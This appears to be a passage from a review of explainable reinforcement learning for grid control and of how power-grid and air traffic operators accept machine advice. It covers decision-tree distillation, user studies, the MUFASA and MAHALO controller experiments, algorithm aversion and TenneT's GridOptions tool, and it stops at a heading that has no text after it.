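Kim and colleagues' system accepts three kinds of alternative. The user can ask for a different action over a given period, for a different style of control, or for an entirely different controller, such as a simple on-off rule. For a change of style, the program adjusts the pump voltages with this formula:

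new action = previous new action + α × (policy's action − previous new action)

The language model translates the user's words, such as "conservative" or "aggressive", into a value of α, which scales the change in voltage. If the last voltage was 4 and the policy outputs 6, a conservative α of 0.5 gives 5, and an aggressive α of 1.5 gives 7. With GPT-4.1, the system matched 96.7 percent of questions to the right explanation tool, but this figure doesn't measure how well people understand the answers.

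A program can also change the situation instead of the action, looking for a slightly different one in which the policy would have chosen the alternative. For example, it might find that the controller would have left the capacitor bank off if the voltage at bus 17 had been 0.96 of its nominal value instead of 0.93. This shows an operator how close the decision was and which measurement to check. Fritz and Bukhsh used the same idea to explain an optimiser. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied such methods to RL only in simplified settings such as gridworlds and Atari games. In a power grid, a change in one voltage always comes with changes in others, and *XRL-LLM* points out that a program that ignores this can produce physically impossible examples.

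An investigator may want to know what the controller should have done. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) searches for the smallest change to the actions that would have led to a better outcome.

### Simulating the consequences of each option

A program can also simulate the outcome of each option instead of explaining the policy's reasons. With nine actions, it could try all of them and list, for each, the lowest voltage, the number of buses outside the limits and the number of switching operations. Operators already test their own remedies this way, so they would not need to learn new concepts. For a plan with several steps, such as TenneT's reconfigurations, the program has to simulate the whole plan.

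This explains the action rather than the policy. That may be all an operator needs to accept the action, but it is much less useful to an engineer who wants to know how the policy will behave in conditions nobody has simulated. The explanation is also only as accurate as the simulator.

### Distilling the policy into a decision tree

Distillation trains a simple model to imitate a complex one. The best-known method for turning an RL policy into a decision tree is VIPER, from 2018. It works as follows:

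1. The trained neural network, called the teacher, controls the system while a program records the states and the teacher's actions.
2. The program fits a decision tree to these examples.
3. The tree controls the system. It makes mistakes and reaches states that the teacher would have avoided, and the program records what the teacher would do there.
4. The program adds these examples to the collection, gives more weight to states in which a wrong action would be costly, and fits a new tree.
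5. After many rounds, the program keeps the tree that performs best.

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* used a simpler procedure on a grid with 14 substations. The researchers collected examples from the teacher once, only from situations with at least one line above 85 percent of its limit. They fitted a tree with 100 leaves, or end points, to these examples. In test situations, the tree chose the teacher's preferred action 78.3 percent of the time.

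Surprisingly, the tree outperformed its teacher, keeping the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 episodes, compared with 37 for the teacher and 3 for doing nothing. The researchers suggest this is because the teacher had not finished learning and still picked actions partly at random, while the tree always takes the same action in the same state.

The teacher relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, whereas the tree relied mainly on which busbar each element was connected to. An engineer who read the tree to find out why the teacher acted would therefore get the wrong answer, even though the two usually take the same action.

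### Explaining switching plans for a German grid

The networks in these studies are small. In *Methoden der Erklärbarkeit von Reinforcement Learning Modellen zur Topologieoptimierung in Übertragungsnetzen*, Jendrian, Tonkoski and Krybus (2026) tried several explanation methods on a model of a German control area with 99 lines and 498 switches. Their agent plans the grid's topology for the following day. For one 25 December, its plan lowered the average load on the busiest line from 108.99 to 85.57 percent of the limit.

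The plan is hard to review because, at any one time, it opens between 12 and 21 bus couplers (the switches that join a substation's two busbars) and moves up to 27 elements from one busbar to the other. Shapley values did not help. The researchers could not compute them fully because they could not extract usable action probabilities from the agent.

Jendrian and colleagues learned more from a simple experiment in which they closed each bus coupler in turn, left the rest of the plan unchanged, and recalculated the load on the busiest line. Closing one coupler raised the load by 5.9 percentage points, and closing either of two others raised it by almost 4. Closing any of the other 37 changed it by less than one point, and for four of the ten couplers with the largest effects, closing them slightly lowered the load. A planner could use these results to ask for a much shorter list of switching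 operations. Testing couplers one at a time can miss combinations that only work together, so someone would also have to simulate the shorter plan.

The researchers also fitted decision trees to the agent's behaviour, but they give two different accounts of the result. In their abstract, they report that the agent mainly follows the time of day and year. On winter days, for example, coupler 4431 is always open in the evening and at night and tends to be closed in the morning. In the slides from the talk, they name line loading as the main factor and show coupler 4431 open all day on 25 December. The two accounts may rest on different data. Even so, an operator who had learned the winter-morning rule would have seen it fail on 25 December.

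None of these methods addresses the plan's main weakness, N-1 security. The slides list the highest line load after the loss of one element for nine half-hourly steps in the early morning. The plan reduced this load in seven steps and increased it in two, once from 134.4 to 152.9 percent. Only four of the nine resulting loads were below 100 percent. The reward did not include N-1 security, and the researchers intend to add it. A planner could discover this problem with an ordinary security calculation, without any explanation of the agent.

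### Do explanations help people predict what an agent will do?

Few researchers have checked whether their explanations work on people. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey that found user studies in only 16 of 74 papers on explainable RL. Towers, Du and colleagues tested four explanation methods on 100 participants. They trained agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman with four goals, such as eating dots or losing a life as quickly as possible. Participants saw an explanation of an agent's decision and picked the agent's goal from the four, so random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

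Participants were right 53.0 percent of the time when they saw a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training. They were right 34.9 percent of the time with a summary of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps, and 28.7 percent with a description of its next action. With a map of the parts of the image that most influenced the action, they were right 22.5 percent of the time, slightly below chance. Of the four methods, the map is the most similar to the input scores in *XRL-LLM*. The two methods that indicated what might happen next did best, which favours simulated consequences over input scores.

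Participants' ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with how well they performed. Those who felt very confident after reading a description of the next action were right in only 20.8 percent of cases. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore argues that researchers should measure what people do with an explanation instead of asking whether they like it.

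*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger effect. Its 70 participants were asked why a simulated robot had failed to make coffee after someone had moved, blocked or removed an object. Participants who saw only the video and some still images found the cause in 26.5 percent of cases. The figure was 64.9 percent for those who also saw pictures of how the surroundings should have looked for the robot to act correctly. The researchers had trained the robot to work only in an unchanged kitchen, so the difference between the pictures was unusually easy to spot. Trust in the agent also rose, although every participant had just watched it fail four times.

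Other studies offer weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) drew diagrams of how the numbers of different units in a strategy game affect each other. Eight experienced players, asked to predict what would happen next, got 8 out of 8 questions right with the diagrams and 4 out of 8 with Shapley values, but the researchers consider the group too small for statistical comparison. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), explanations of when a team of search-and-rescue agents would do a task, and why it had not done one, helped people predict the team's behaviour.

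*xSRL* (2024) divided 270 participants into groups of 30 and asked them about safe and unsafe navigation agents. With explanations of single decisions, participants answered 68.9 percent of questions correctly for safe agents and 48.1 percent for unsafe ones. When the researchers added a summary of the whole policy, the figures rose to 77.4 and 60.4 percent. Participants still understood the unsafe agents less well, although these are the agents an operator most needs to recognise.

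Most participants in these studies were students, gamers or members of the public, and they made predictions about games and simple simulations. No participant had to decide whether to act on an agent's advice, unlike the air traffic controllers in the experiments described in the next section.

### Plausible but unfaithful explanations

A convincing explanation can lead to overreliance. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 people, though not with RL. Participants judged from a short profile whether a person had a high income or whether a student would pass a course. All of them saw a language model's prediction, and three quarters also saw a written explanation of it. Participants followed the prediction more often when a neutrally worded explanation came with it, but their decisions were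 no more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests that accuracy did not improve because they also followed wrong predictions more often, by at least as much as correct ones.

If this carries over to control rooms, explanations like those *XRL-LLM* produces would increase acceptance without improving decisions. For example, one explanation that the paper presents as good attributes the low voltage at bus 17 to heavy load in a downstream branch and recommends switching on the capacitor bank at bus 24. In the standard 33-bus network, however, bus 17 is at the far end of the main line and has nothing downstream. Bus 24 is on a different branch, which leaves the main line close to the substation, so a capacitor there can do little to raise the voltage at bus 17. The explanation reads well, and someone without a network diagram would have no reason to doubt it.

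Some methods are designed to produce plausible explanations. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes systems that learn from explanations people wrote for an agent's actions. These systems learn what a person would say about an action, whether or not that was the agent's reason.

Researchers have responded with tests of faithfulness. *XRL-LLM* changes the load at a high-scoring bus in the simulator to move the bus's voltage towards its nominal value, then recalculates the whole network and runs the policy again. The score counts as faithful if the policy chooses a different action. Across the top three inputs, the action changed in 52 percent of cases under light demand and 81 percent under the heaviest demand. The abstract of the published version concludes that such scores are most reliable when the stakes are highest.

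The test doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Changing the load at one bus also changes the voltages at others, any of which may have altered the decision. Under heavy demand, the policy may also react to almost any change. The study does not report how often the action changed after a correction at a bus with a low score, so the 81 percent figure is hard to interpret. The test also covers only the scores, not the sentences the operator reads.

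The quality ratings depend only weakly on faithfulness. When the researchers replaced KernelSHAP with a cruder method, faithfulness fell from 0.65 to 0.46, but the texts' average rating fell only from 4.08 to 3.72. When they removed the background knowledge about the grid, the rating fell from 4.23 to 2.80. They did not try leaving the scores out. A language model given the voltages, the action and a description of the network could probably write a well-rated justification without any information about the policy.

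Another common test measures how often an explanatory model predicts the policy's actions. Zhang and colleagues' diagrams predicted 86.0 percent of actions in a simplified strategy game, compared with 80.3 percent for a decision tree. The tree did better in the much simpler task of balancing a pole on a cart, predicting 94.1 percent of actions compared with the diagrams' 91.4 percent. But a model that predicts the policy's actions may not reach them by the same reasoning, as the distilled grid tree showed. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe their diagrams as models of the policy's behaviour, not of its internal reasoning.

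### Using a readable policy instead

Faithfulness is not a problem if the readable model is itself the controller. *Interpretable Policy Distillation* cites a growing view that readable models are preferable to opaque ones in high-stakes settings if they perform about equally well. Engineers can also correct a decision tree more easily than a neural network, for example by blocking a branch that leads to an unacceptable action.

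Reading the distilled grid tree is useful because it shows that a single leaf covers 89.6 percent of the examples and always leads to the same reconfiguration of one substation. An engineer can then ask whether that rule would still work on a grid with a different layout or different loads, which the researchers doubt. Under the tree's control, one line also briefly exceeded 120 percent of its limit in one test scenario. The researchers therefore do not consider the tree certified as safe and want contingency checks and action filters around it.

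A tree of this size is easier to audit than to use under time pressure, because a decision can involve up to 18 successive tests. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, argue that users of a deployed system need fast, concise explanations that do not distract them, while developers can work with exhaustive ones. Larger models soon become unreadable. The researchers who trained this tree also trained a forest of 100 trees, which had 190,628 nodes and performed no better than the single tree.

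The distilled tree outperformed its teacher, but the teacher was only half-trained, so this is weak evidence against the usual argument that readable policies perform worse. On average, the tree kept the grid running for 78 percent of the three-week test period, about 20 percentage points less than Zetto and colleagues' search agent achieved on a grid of the same size. The tests were not identical, but the gap is too large for an operating company to ignore. However, the search agent's performance comes mostly from search rather than an opaque network, and an operator can follow and repeat its simulations.

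## Air traffic controllers and machine advice that differs from their own

To find out how much strategic conformance matters, researchers have given air traffic controllers some advice that matched their own way of working and some that did not. The advice was about resolving conflicts between aircraft. Two aircraft are in conflict when their present courses would bring them within 5 nautical miles of each other horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically (the limits for en-route traffic, between airports). A controller can usually resolve a conflict safely in several ways, such as turning either aircraft left or right or changing its speed.

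### Replaying controllers' own solutions

In a European project called MUFASA, Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn studied whether controllers would accept a machine that resolved conflicts exactly as they do. Nobody could build such a machine, so the researchers recorded controllers' solutions and presented them as a computer's advice. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) gives a full account.

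Sixteen controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland took part, with an average of 2.5 years' experience. In the first week, they resolved conflicts without help in two-minute scenarios that ran at four times real speed. The scenarios used four basic traffic situations, each in four versions, which the researchers disguised by rotating the map and renaming the waypoints. In the fourth week, the same controllers worked through the scenarios again, now with advice on the screen and 15 seconds to accept or reject it. Half of the advice came from the controller's own earlier solutions, and half from a colleague who had resolved the same conflict differently, for example by moving the other aircraft. The researchers told the controllers that the advice would always resolve the conflict, but not necessarily in the best way. In interviews afterwards, the controllers said they had not recognised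 their own solutions.

| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average agreement (in standard deviations from the mean) | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

All three differences were statistically significant. Controllers received no reasons for either kind of advice, so a difference in explanation cannot account for these results. The most likely cause is that the strategy was unfamiliar, but the experiment doesn't fully separate unfamiliarity from opacity. Controllers immediately see the purpose of a familiar solution, so familiar advice is easier to understand as well as more agreeable.

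The effect also had limits. Controllers accepted more than half of the advice that went against their own approach, and rejected a quarter of the advice that matched it. Of 512 pieces of advice, they rejected 175, made up of 64 of their own solutions and 111 of their colleagues'. If they had rejected their colleagues' solutions only as often as their own, there would have been 47 fewer rejections. On this reckoning, unfamiliar strategy accounts for about a quarter of the refusals. (The total of 512 is puzzling, because the procedure that Westin describes would produce only 256.)

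Task load mattered about as much as strategy. Controllers accepted 74.6 percent of the advice in busy traffic, compared with 57.0 percent in light traffic. Westin suspects that under time pressure they did not fully evaluate the advice. In interviews, some said they felt driven by the display when the workload was high. The experiment included no bad advice, so it is impossible to tell whether they were too trusting. A high acceptance rate in a busy control room may mean only that operators have no time to object.

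The researchers also varied what happened if the 15 seconds ran out. In one setting the advice lapsed, as in advisory mode. In the other the computer carried it out, as in closed-loop control under supervision. They found no effect, probably because controllers nearly always answered in time.

### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015) reports a follow-up study with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. It considers three possible reasons why people had rejected their own solutions: inconsistency, bias against machines and the design of the display.

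To measure consistency, the researchers had each controller resolve the same disguised conflict four times. The controllers' general approach was fairly stable. Seven consistently steered the aircraft they had chosen behind the other one, four consistently steered it in front, and three did each twice. The details varied much more, and only three controllers consistently picked the same aircraft and turned it right. Controllers' own accounts were also unreliable. Seven consistently had one particular aircraft pass behind the other, but when the researchers asked afterwards how they would prefer to resolve the conflict, nobody named that outcome and four named the opposite.

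A controller's solution from three weeks ago may therefore differ from the one they would choose today. The follow-up paper also mentions that some of MUFASA's replays were averages of a controller's repeated solutions rather than exact copies. Inconsistency is the most plausible of the three reasons. If it is the right one, the 75 percent acceptance rate probably understates how often controllers would accept advice that matched their intentions at that moment.

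A test for bias against machine advice was inconclusive. Five experienced controllers received advice labelled as coming from either a human controller or automation, and accepted it in 19 of 20 cases. With only one rejection, the test could hardly show whether the label affected acceptance. In a questionnaire, the controllers tended to rate the "human" solutions as slightly safer and more like their own, although the solutions under the two labels were identical. Two of the five said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, so acceptance is weak evidence of agreement.

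The nine trainees compared two versions of a display that marks which headings would lead to a conflict. They said the more detailed version made the reasons for the advice easier to understand, but they accepted the same share of advice with both. They accepted 14 of 18 matching solutions and 12 of 18 non-matching ones, a difference in the same direction as in MUFASA but far too small to be statistically significant. The study is a weak test of explanation because both displays showed only the surrounding traffic, not why the machine had picked one safe heading over another.

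### Varying familiarity and explanation separately

A later European project, MAHALO, independently varied whether the advice matched the controller's approach and whether the controller could understand it. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* presents these two factors as a four-cell grid. In one cell, the controller's reaction is "It's doing a strange thing, but I understand why", so the explanation has succeeded but the disagreement remains. In the opposite cell, the machine advises what the controller would have done, but the controller doesn't understand its reasons.

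Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, report the main experiment. They recruited 34 controllers and analysed data from 32, of whom 18 were in Italy and 14 in Sweden. These controllers had much more experience than the Shannon group, with averages of 21 and 17 years. They first resolved 36 conflicts without help. Four to six weeks later, they received three kinds of advice:

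- Optimal advice came from RL. The researchers used Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each available action. The agent adjusted the settings of a conventional conflict-resolution algorithm, mainly how far apart to keep the aircraft and how early to act. It learned to keep aircraft separated with the smallest detours, without any data from controllers.
- Group advice came from imitation. A neural network learned from images of traffic situations and the solutions that the controllers as a group had chosen.
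- Personal advice was meant to come from a network that imitated the individual, but there was too little data to train one for each person. The researchers instead looked for patterns in each controller's six solutions to a conflict and derived the advice from those.

Each kind of advice appeared with three levels of explanation. The lowest was a line showing the recommended heading. The middle level added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, and the highest added a short text that included how close the aircraft would come to each other. With two traffic scenarios, this made 18 runs for each controller.

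The agreement ratings produced no consistent winner:

| Simulation | Higher agreement | Lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, scenario A | Optimal | Personal, group |
| Italy, scenario B | No overall difference | No overall difference |
| Sweden, scenario A | Personal, optimal | Group |
| Sweden, scenario B | Personal, group | Optimal |

One reason is that "optimal" advice differed between the two countries, because the researchers had given the RL agent different options. In Italy, it advised small, early turns and aimed to keep the aircraft about 7 nautical miles apart. In Sweden, it acted much later and aimed for more than 10. The controllers' corrections reflect this difference. In scenario A, the Italians changed the planned distance by an average of 0.54 nautical miles for optimal advice and 1.62 for personal advice. The Swedes changed it by 2.02 for optimal advice and 0.70 for personal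 advice.

The personal advice did not always closely match the controller's own approach. Most controllers had varied their solutions in the first round, and in scenario A the Italians rated the optimal advice as closer to their own approach than the personal advice was. Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable. The Swedish results support this, but the Italian results do not, at least for the form of personalisation they were able to build.

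A further analysis provides stronger evidence that strategy matters. The researchers split the controllers into two groups by how close their usual separation distance was to that of the optimal advice. The closer group generally responded more favourably. With the fullest explanation in the Italian scenario B, controllers in this group typically left the distance unchanged, while the others typically changed it by 2.57 nautical miles.

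More explanation did not increase acceptance overall. If anything, acceptance was slightly lower. A difference between the two groups of controllers may explain this. In the Italian scenario A, when the display showed only a line, the controllers whose preferences were further from the advice agreed with it more than the others did. With the fullest explanation the order reversed, although the new difference was not statistically significant. The text gave the exact distance the machine was aiming for, so these controllers could see that it was not the one they wanted. The groups had only seven to nine members and the researchers made dozens of comparisons, so this result is only suggestive. If it holds, a faithful explanation can lower acceptance by revealing an existing disagreement.

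Westin and colleagues argue that transparency should help people decide whether a solution suits the situation, so an explanation can succeed whether or not they accept the solution. Their texts did not explain why the machine's distance was better than the controller's own, which a sceptical controller would most want to know. MAHALO therefore does not rule out that contrastive explanations, which make this comparison, would persuade people, and Westin and colleagues recommend trying them next. Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) continue research on the question in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, where ATCOs are air traffic controllers. CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems* reports that controllers in MAHALO were open to using the system but less keen to act on its solutions without inspecting them first.

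### Losing confidence after seeing a machine err

People may also refuse advice because of algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon a machine after seeing it make mistakes, even if it makes fewer than a person would. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) demonstrated this in five studies with more than 2,300 students and other members of the public.

In a typical study, participants used data from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Some first saw a statistical model's predictions alongside the actual results, some saw how their own predictions had turned out, and others saw both or neither. Participants then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their bonus payment.

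The model was more accurate in all five studies. In a second task, ranking US states by airline passengers, people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Participants who had seen the model's results were still less likely to choose it, including most of those who had seen it outperform them. They lost confidence in the model after seeing its mistakes, but larger human mistakes mostly didn't change their confidence in people.

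The same experiments contain evidence against a general dislike of machines. Participants who had not seen the model's results were more confident in it than in human predictions. Similarly, Westin's review of earlier research reports that people often trust automated advice more than human advice at first, then lose that trust more sharply after an error. It also cites a study of professional controllers who kept using a conflict-detection aid even though 45 percent of its alarms were false. They cross-checked the alarms against the raw data, and safety did not suffer.

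Giving people a little control over a model's predictions can greatly reduce their aversion to using it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 288 people to predict school pupils' test results, and told them that a model was off by an average of 17.5 percentiles. When participants had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, 32 percent chose the model. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 76 percent chose it, and they adjusted its predictions by an average of only 4.71 percentiles. When they could overrule half of the predictions, 73 percent chose it. People who could make adjustments also earned more, because they relied more on the model. In a later experiment, the size of the permitted adjustment did not affect how many people chose the model.

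How far these results apply to control rooms is uncertain. The participants were not experts in the task, could lose only a few dollars, and did not have to justify their choice to anyone. Professionals might be more averse to using a model. Dietvorst and colleagues found signs that people resist a model more when it competes with their own predictions than with someone else's, and they cite research in which expertise reduced reliance on an algorithm. But professionals get to know a tool over months and can check its output, as the controllers with the false alarms did. A single choice between two forecasters also captures little of how trust works on the job. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), which draws on observation of British controllers and interviews with them, describes trust as something they maintain in everyday practice within a larger system of people and technology.

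Algorithm aversion also poorly explains the refusals in MUFASA, where all the advice resolved the conflict, so controllers had no failure to react to. MAHALO's finding about adjustments looks more useful. Its controllers could change a recommended heading by a few degrees before accepting it, and they often did. Grid advice is harder to adjust, because a bus coupler is either open or closed and changing one step of a switching plan may invalidate the rest.

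### Familiar advice or better advice

If operators prefer advice that resembles their own plans, engineers could train a policy to act as operators do. Westin and colleagues mention an RL agent that reproduced controllers' best practices. They also describe an experiment with twelve novices, in which a network trained on one person predicted that person's solutions better than a network trained on the whole group. The predictions were best for people who solved conflicts consistently. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) links this approach to the global shortage of controllers and their heavy workload.

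However, a perfect imitation never proposes anything the operator would not have thought of. It might save time, but it gives up the better solutions that engineers wanted from RL. The size of that loss depends on the task. MAHALO did not measure flight distance or delay, so the experiment doesn't show what the optimal advice would have gained. On power grids, Zetto and colleagues' agent learned better when it could also choose unconventional arrangements, so the loss there could be considerable.

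A policy that imitates people also copies their mistakes, and operators are unlikely to question a plan they would have chosen themselves. In MUFASA, controllers accepted advice more often when it matched their own, even though all the advice was workable and safe. Westin sees an ethical problem, since a system that matches its user's style can gain trust regardless of how well it performs. Controllers also disagree with each other, so it is unclear whom the policy should imitate. In one Swedish scenario, they liked the advice based on the whole group least, but advice tailored to one person may confuse the colleague who takes over the shift.

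Westin, Borst and Hilburn suggest starting with familiar advice and gradually moving towards better solutions as trust grows. They did not test this plan. An obvious weakness is that the controllers' trust would be based on experience with a kind of advice the system no longer gives. At the very least, the operating company would have to tell controllers about each change.

Some unfamiliar advice is worse than the controller's own plan. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, point out that mathematically optimised routes often look "erratic or robotic" to controllers and are harder to give to pilots in standard radio phrases. A controller who rejects a route for that reason has noticed a real drawback that the optimiser's objective leaves out. Engineers could add it, but Kent and colleagues consider such preferences extremely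 hard to express in a cost function.

It may be easier to let controllers set the quantity they care about most, which MAHALO's results suggest is the separation distance. A controller could choose a preferred distance above the legal minimum, and the program would find the best route that respects it. Westin and colleagues propose research on this option. It would keep much of the benefit of optimisation and give people the kind of limited control that worked in the forecasting experiments.

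A display can also show controllers the range of safe options and let them choose. The Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre introduced such a display in 2024. Zou, Lyu and Borst write in *Solution space path planning* (2026) that these displays help controllers but often do not lead to the best solutions. They therefore developed a program that uses the same representation to search for routes with several turns. Its fastest version takes about 3 milliseconds per route, so a controller could try out alternatives without waiting. They chose search over machine learning because people can trace each step of a search, and because learned systems still face problems with trust and certification. They have not yet tested with controllers whether the program is easier to understand or its routes more acceptable.

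## Recommendation tools tried by grid, rail and air operators

The Dutch grid company TenneT also uses search instead of machine learning in GridOptions, a control-room tool that recommends ways to reconfigure substations so that lines do not overload. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) calls it the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission company in one place and "one of the first" in another. Its use by operators in a working control room provides a kind of evidence that competitions and laboratory experiments cannot.

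### How GridOptions finds its plans

*GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) describes a first version of the tool for a part of the 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations. Cheap land there has attracted many solar parks, so operators face unfamiliar flow patterns. They check the next day's forecasts every evening and can wait about an hour for the tool's results. A plan from the tool specifies the substation connections for every time step of the day.

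The program works in five steps:

1. It calculates the line loads for every permitted arrangement at every time step, both with all elements in service and after single outages. A simplified formula makes this fast enough. The program leaves out arrangements with more than three open bus couplers, and those in which a single outage would cut off part of the grid.
2. From the arrangements that stay within the security limits, it selects those that remain usable for long stretches, while making sure that every time step has enough of them.
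3. It links these arrangements into plans for the whole day. The cost of a plan is a weighted sum of line loads, switching operations and open bus couplers, and a standard shortest-path algorithm finds the cheapest plans. The program repeats this with many randomly chosen sets of weights.
4. It groups similar plans and keeps 20 to 30 that differ in what they achieve and in which substations they use.
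5. The simulator that operators already rely on calculates the full results for these plans, again including single outages.

An invented example shows why the program varies the weights in step 3. Suppose the day has three periods. In the normal arrangement, the busiest line carries 80, 98 and 80 percent of its limit. With one substation split in two, it carries 85, 75 and 85 percent. A plan's score is the sum of the three loads plus a penalty for each switching operation, and a lower score is better.

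| Plan | Sum of loads | Switching operations | Cost at 5 per operation | Cost at 12 | Cost at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the normal arrangement | 258 | 0 | 258 | 258 | **258** |
| Split the substation in the middle period only | 235 | 2 | **245** | 259 | 275 |
| Split it for the whole day | 245 | 1 | 250 | **257** | 265 |

Each plan scores best under one of the three penalties. An RL controller's reward usually has a single fixed weighting, so it would propose only one of these plans. GridOptions can offer all three and leave the trade-off to the operator.

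GridOptions therefore contains no trained policy. Viebahn and colleagues mention machine learning only as one possible way to speed up later versions. The plans come from a systematic search that ends in a simulator operators know, so operators' acceptance of them is weak evidence that they would accept a neural network's advice. The plans also come with the N-1 results that Grid2Op's basic rules leave out, so the lack of guarantees is less of a problem.

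However, checking every arrangement becomes impractical as the area grows. A learned policy could avoid this search, but *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) warns that RL models for this task often learn to do nothing, because the normal arrangement is usually good enough and better ones are rare. Another option is to make the search faster, and planners at two European grid companies are testing a program that does this, according to *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026). The incentive is large, since managing congestion cost Germany €2.9 billion in 2024.

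An operator could check plans suggested by a neural network in the same way. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes a demonstration in which a trained policy guides a search for switching actions when the grid leaves its safe state. The operator receives a ranked list and can test each candidate in a simulation before choosing. The operator is less certain that the list is complete, however, because a guided search may miss a better arrangement. A search that checks every arrangement can establish that no better one exists, at least according to its simplified formula.

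### Several plans with their consequences

The GridOptions dashboard first shows the default plan, in which all bus couplers stay closed and which operators prefer whenever it works. A table shows the highest line load at each time step, with and without an outage, and marks high values in yellow and red. Operators can then add other plans to the table and see how many substations each one changes, and when. On one example day, the default plan leads to overloads in many hours if an element fails. Switching two substations in the morning prevents nearly all of these overloads.

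Viebahn and colleagues report that simple plans often reduce the load on congested lines by 10 to 20 percent. They also write that the program's plans are significantly better than the plans that operators often consider, but they leave the detailed analysis to a separate article.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions as a form of evaluative AI, an approach taken from a 2023 paper by Tim Miller. A conventional recommender gives one answer, which the user can only accept or reject. An evaluative tool presents evidence for and against several options and leaves the judgement to the user. Leyli-abadi and colleagues expect this to reduce both overreliance and unjustified rejection, because it uses the operator's expertise.

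GridOptions only partly fits this idea. The title of Miller's paper refers to "hypothesis-driven decision support", which suggests that the user's own idea should be among the options. Leyli-abadi and colleagues list as a missing function the ability for operators to enter their own plans and compare them with the program's. The program also narrows a huge number of possible plans down to 20 or 30, so operators cannot consider the rest.

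In its first deployment, the tool offered even less choice, because TenneT gave operators a fixed shortlist of plans. It did so because calculating new plans every day took too long, and Viebahn and colleagues feared that daily changes would overwhelm operators, who need to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can use it. Each day, the program only calculates what the listed plans would do under the new forecast. The search for new plans runs separately on data from past days. The developers update the list less often, for example once a month, after evaluating new plans with the operators.

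The shortlist lets operators decide without time pressure whether a plan is acceptable in principle, separately from whether it suits the day. An RL agent's proposal raises both questions at once. The shortlist is a practical way to handle unfamiliar strategies without requiring the program to imitate its users. However, the best plan for an unusual day may not be on the list, and Viebahn and colleagues do not report how much using the shortlist reduces congestion relief.

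### Testing GridOptions with its eight users

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions in TenneT's control room with all eight of its users, who were senior operators. Each operator worked through 11 small tasks and filled in a questionnaire about trust and acceptance. The researchers chose three of them for a second session, two because their results in the first were excellent and one because that operator had done less well. These three carried out broader tasks in their own way while the researchers recorded them, then rated workload and usability on standard questionnaires.

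| Measure | Score (0–100) | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the 11 tasks | 90 | 8 |
| Trust and acceptance | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0.0 | 3 |
| Match with the way of working the designers expected | 100 | 3 |
| Consistency between operators | 99.3 | 3 |

Four operators completed the first set of tasks without help, two had a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. Nobody failed a task. The usability and workload scores are less informative because they come from only three people, two of them chosen for their skill. The workload score of zero also suggests that the tasks were too easy to reveal any burden. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that results might differ in a more stressful situation.

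The operators could use GridOptions easily, but their trust was only moderate. They had little experience with AI tools and were neutral about relying on them, but positive about the tools' potential to support their work. They differed in how much transparency they wanted. Part of the questionnaire asked about AI tools in general, so the trust score does not measure trust in GridOptions alone.

The recordings provide better evidence about what operators need to know. The operators first looked for overloads in the default plan and checked which lines were affected. They then added alternative plans, picked the best one and examined its line loads in detail. Finally, they opened a drawing of the substation to see the exact switching actions. They sometimes skipped this last step because they already knew the actions, which is expected with a fixed shortlist. None of the 20 steps the researchers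 identified involved finding out how the program arrived at a plan. The operators might have used such an explanation if the dashboard had offered one, but they completed their tasks without it.

Viebahn and colleagues point out that the study did not test what operators do with bad advice. It also had no comparison group that received a single recommendation, so it cannot confirm that evaluative AI reduces overreliance. The researchers did not report how often operators carried out a recommended plan on the real grid, which would be the most direct measure of acceptance. Two of the five researchers worked at TenneT, and one of them had helped develop the tool.

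### A neural-network recommender in a US pilot study

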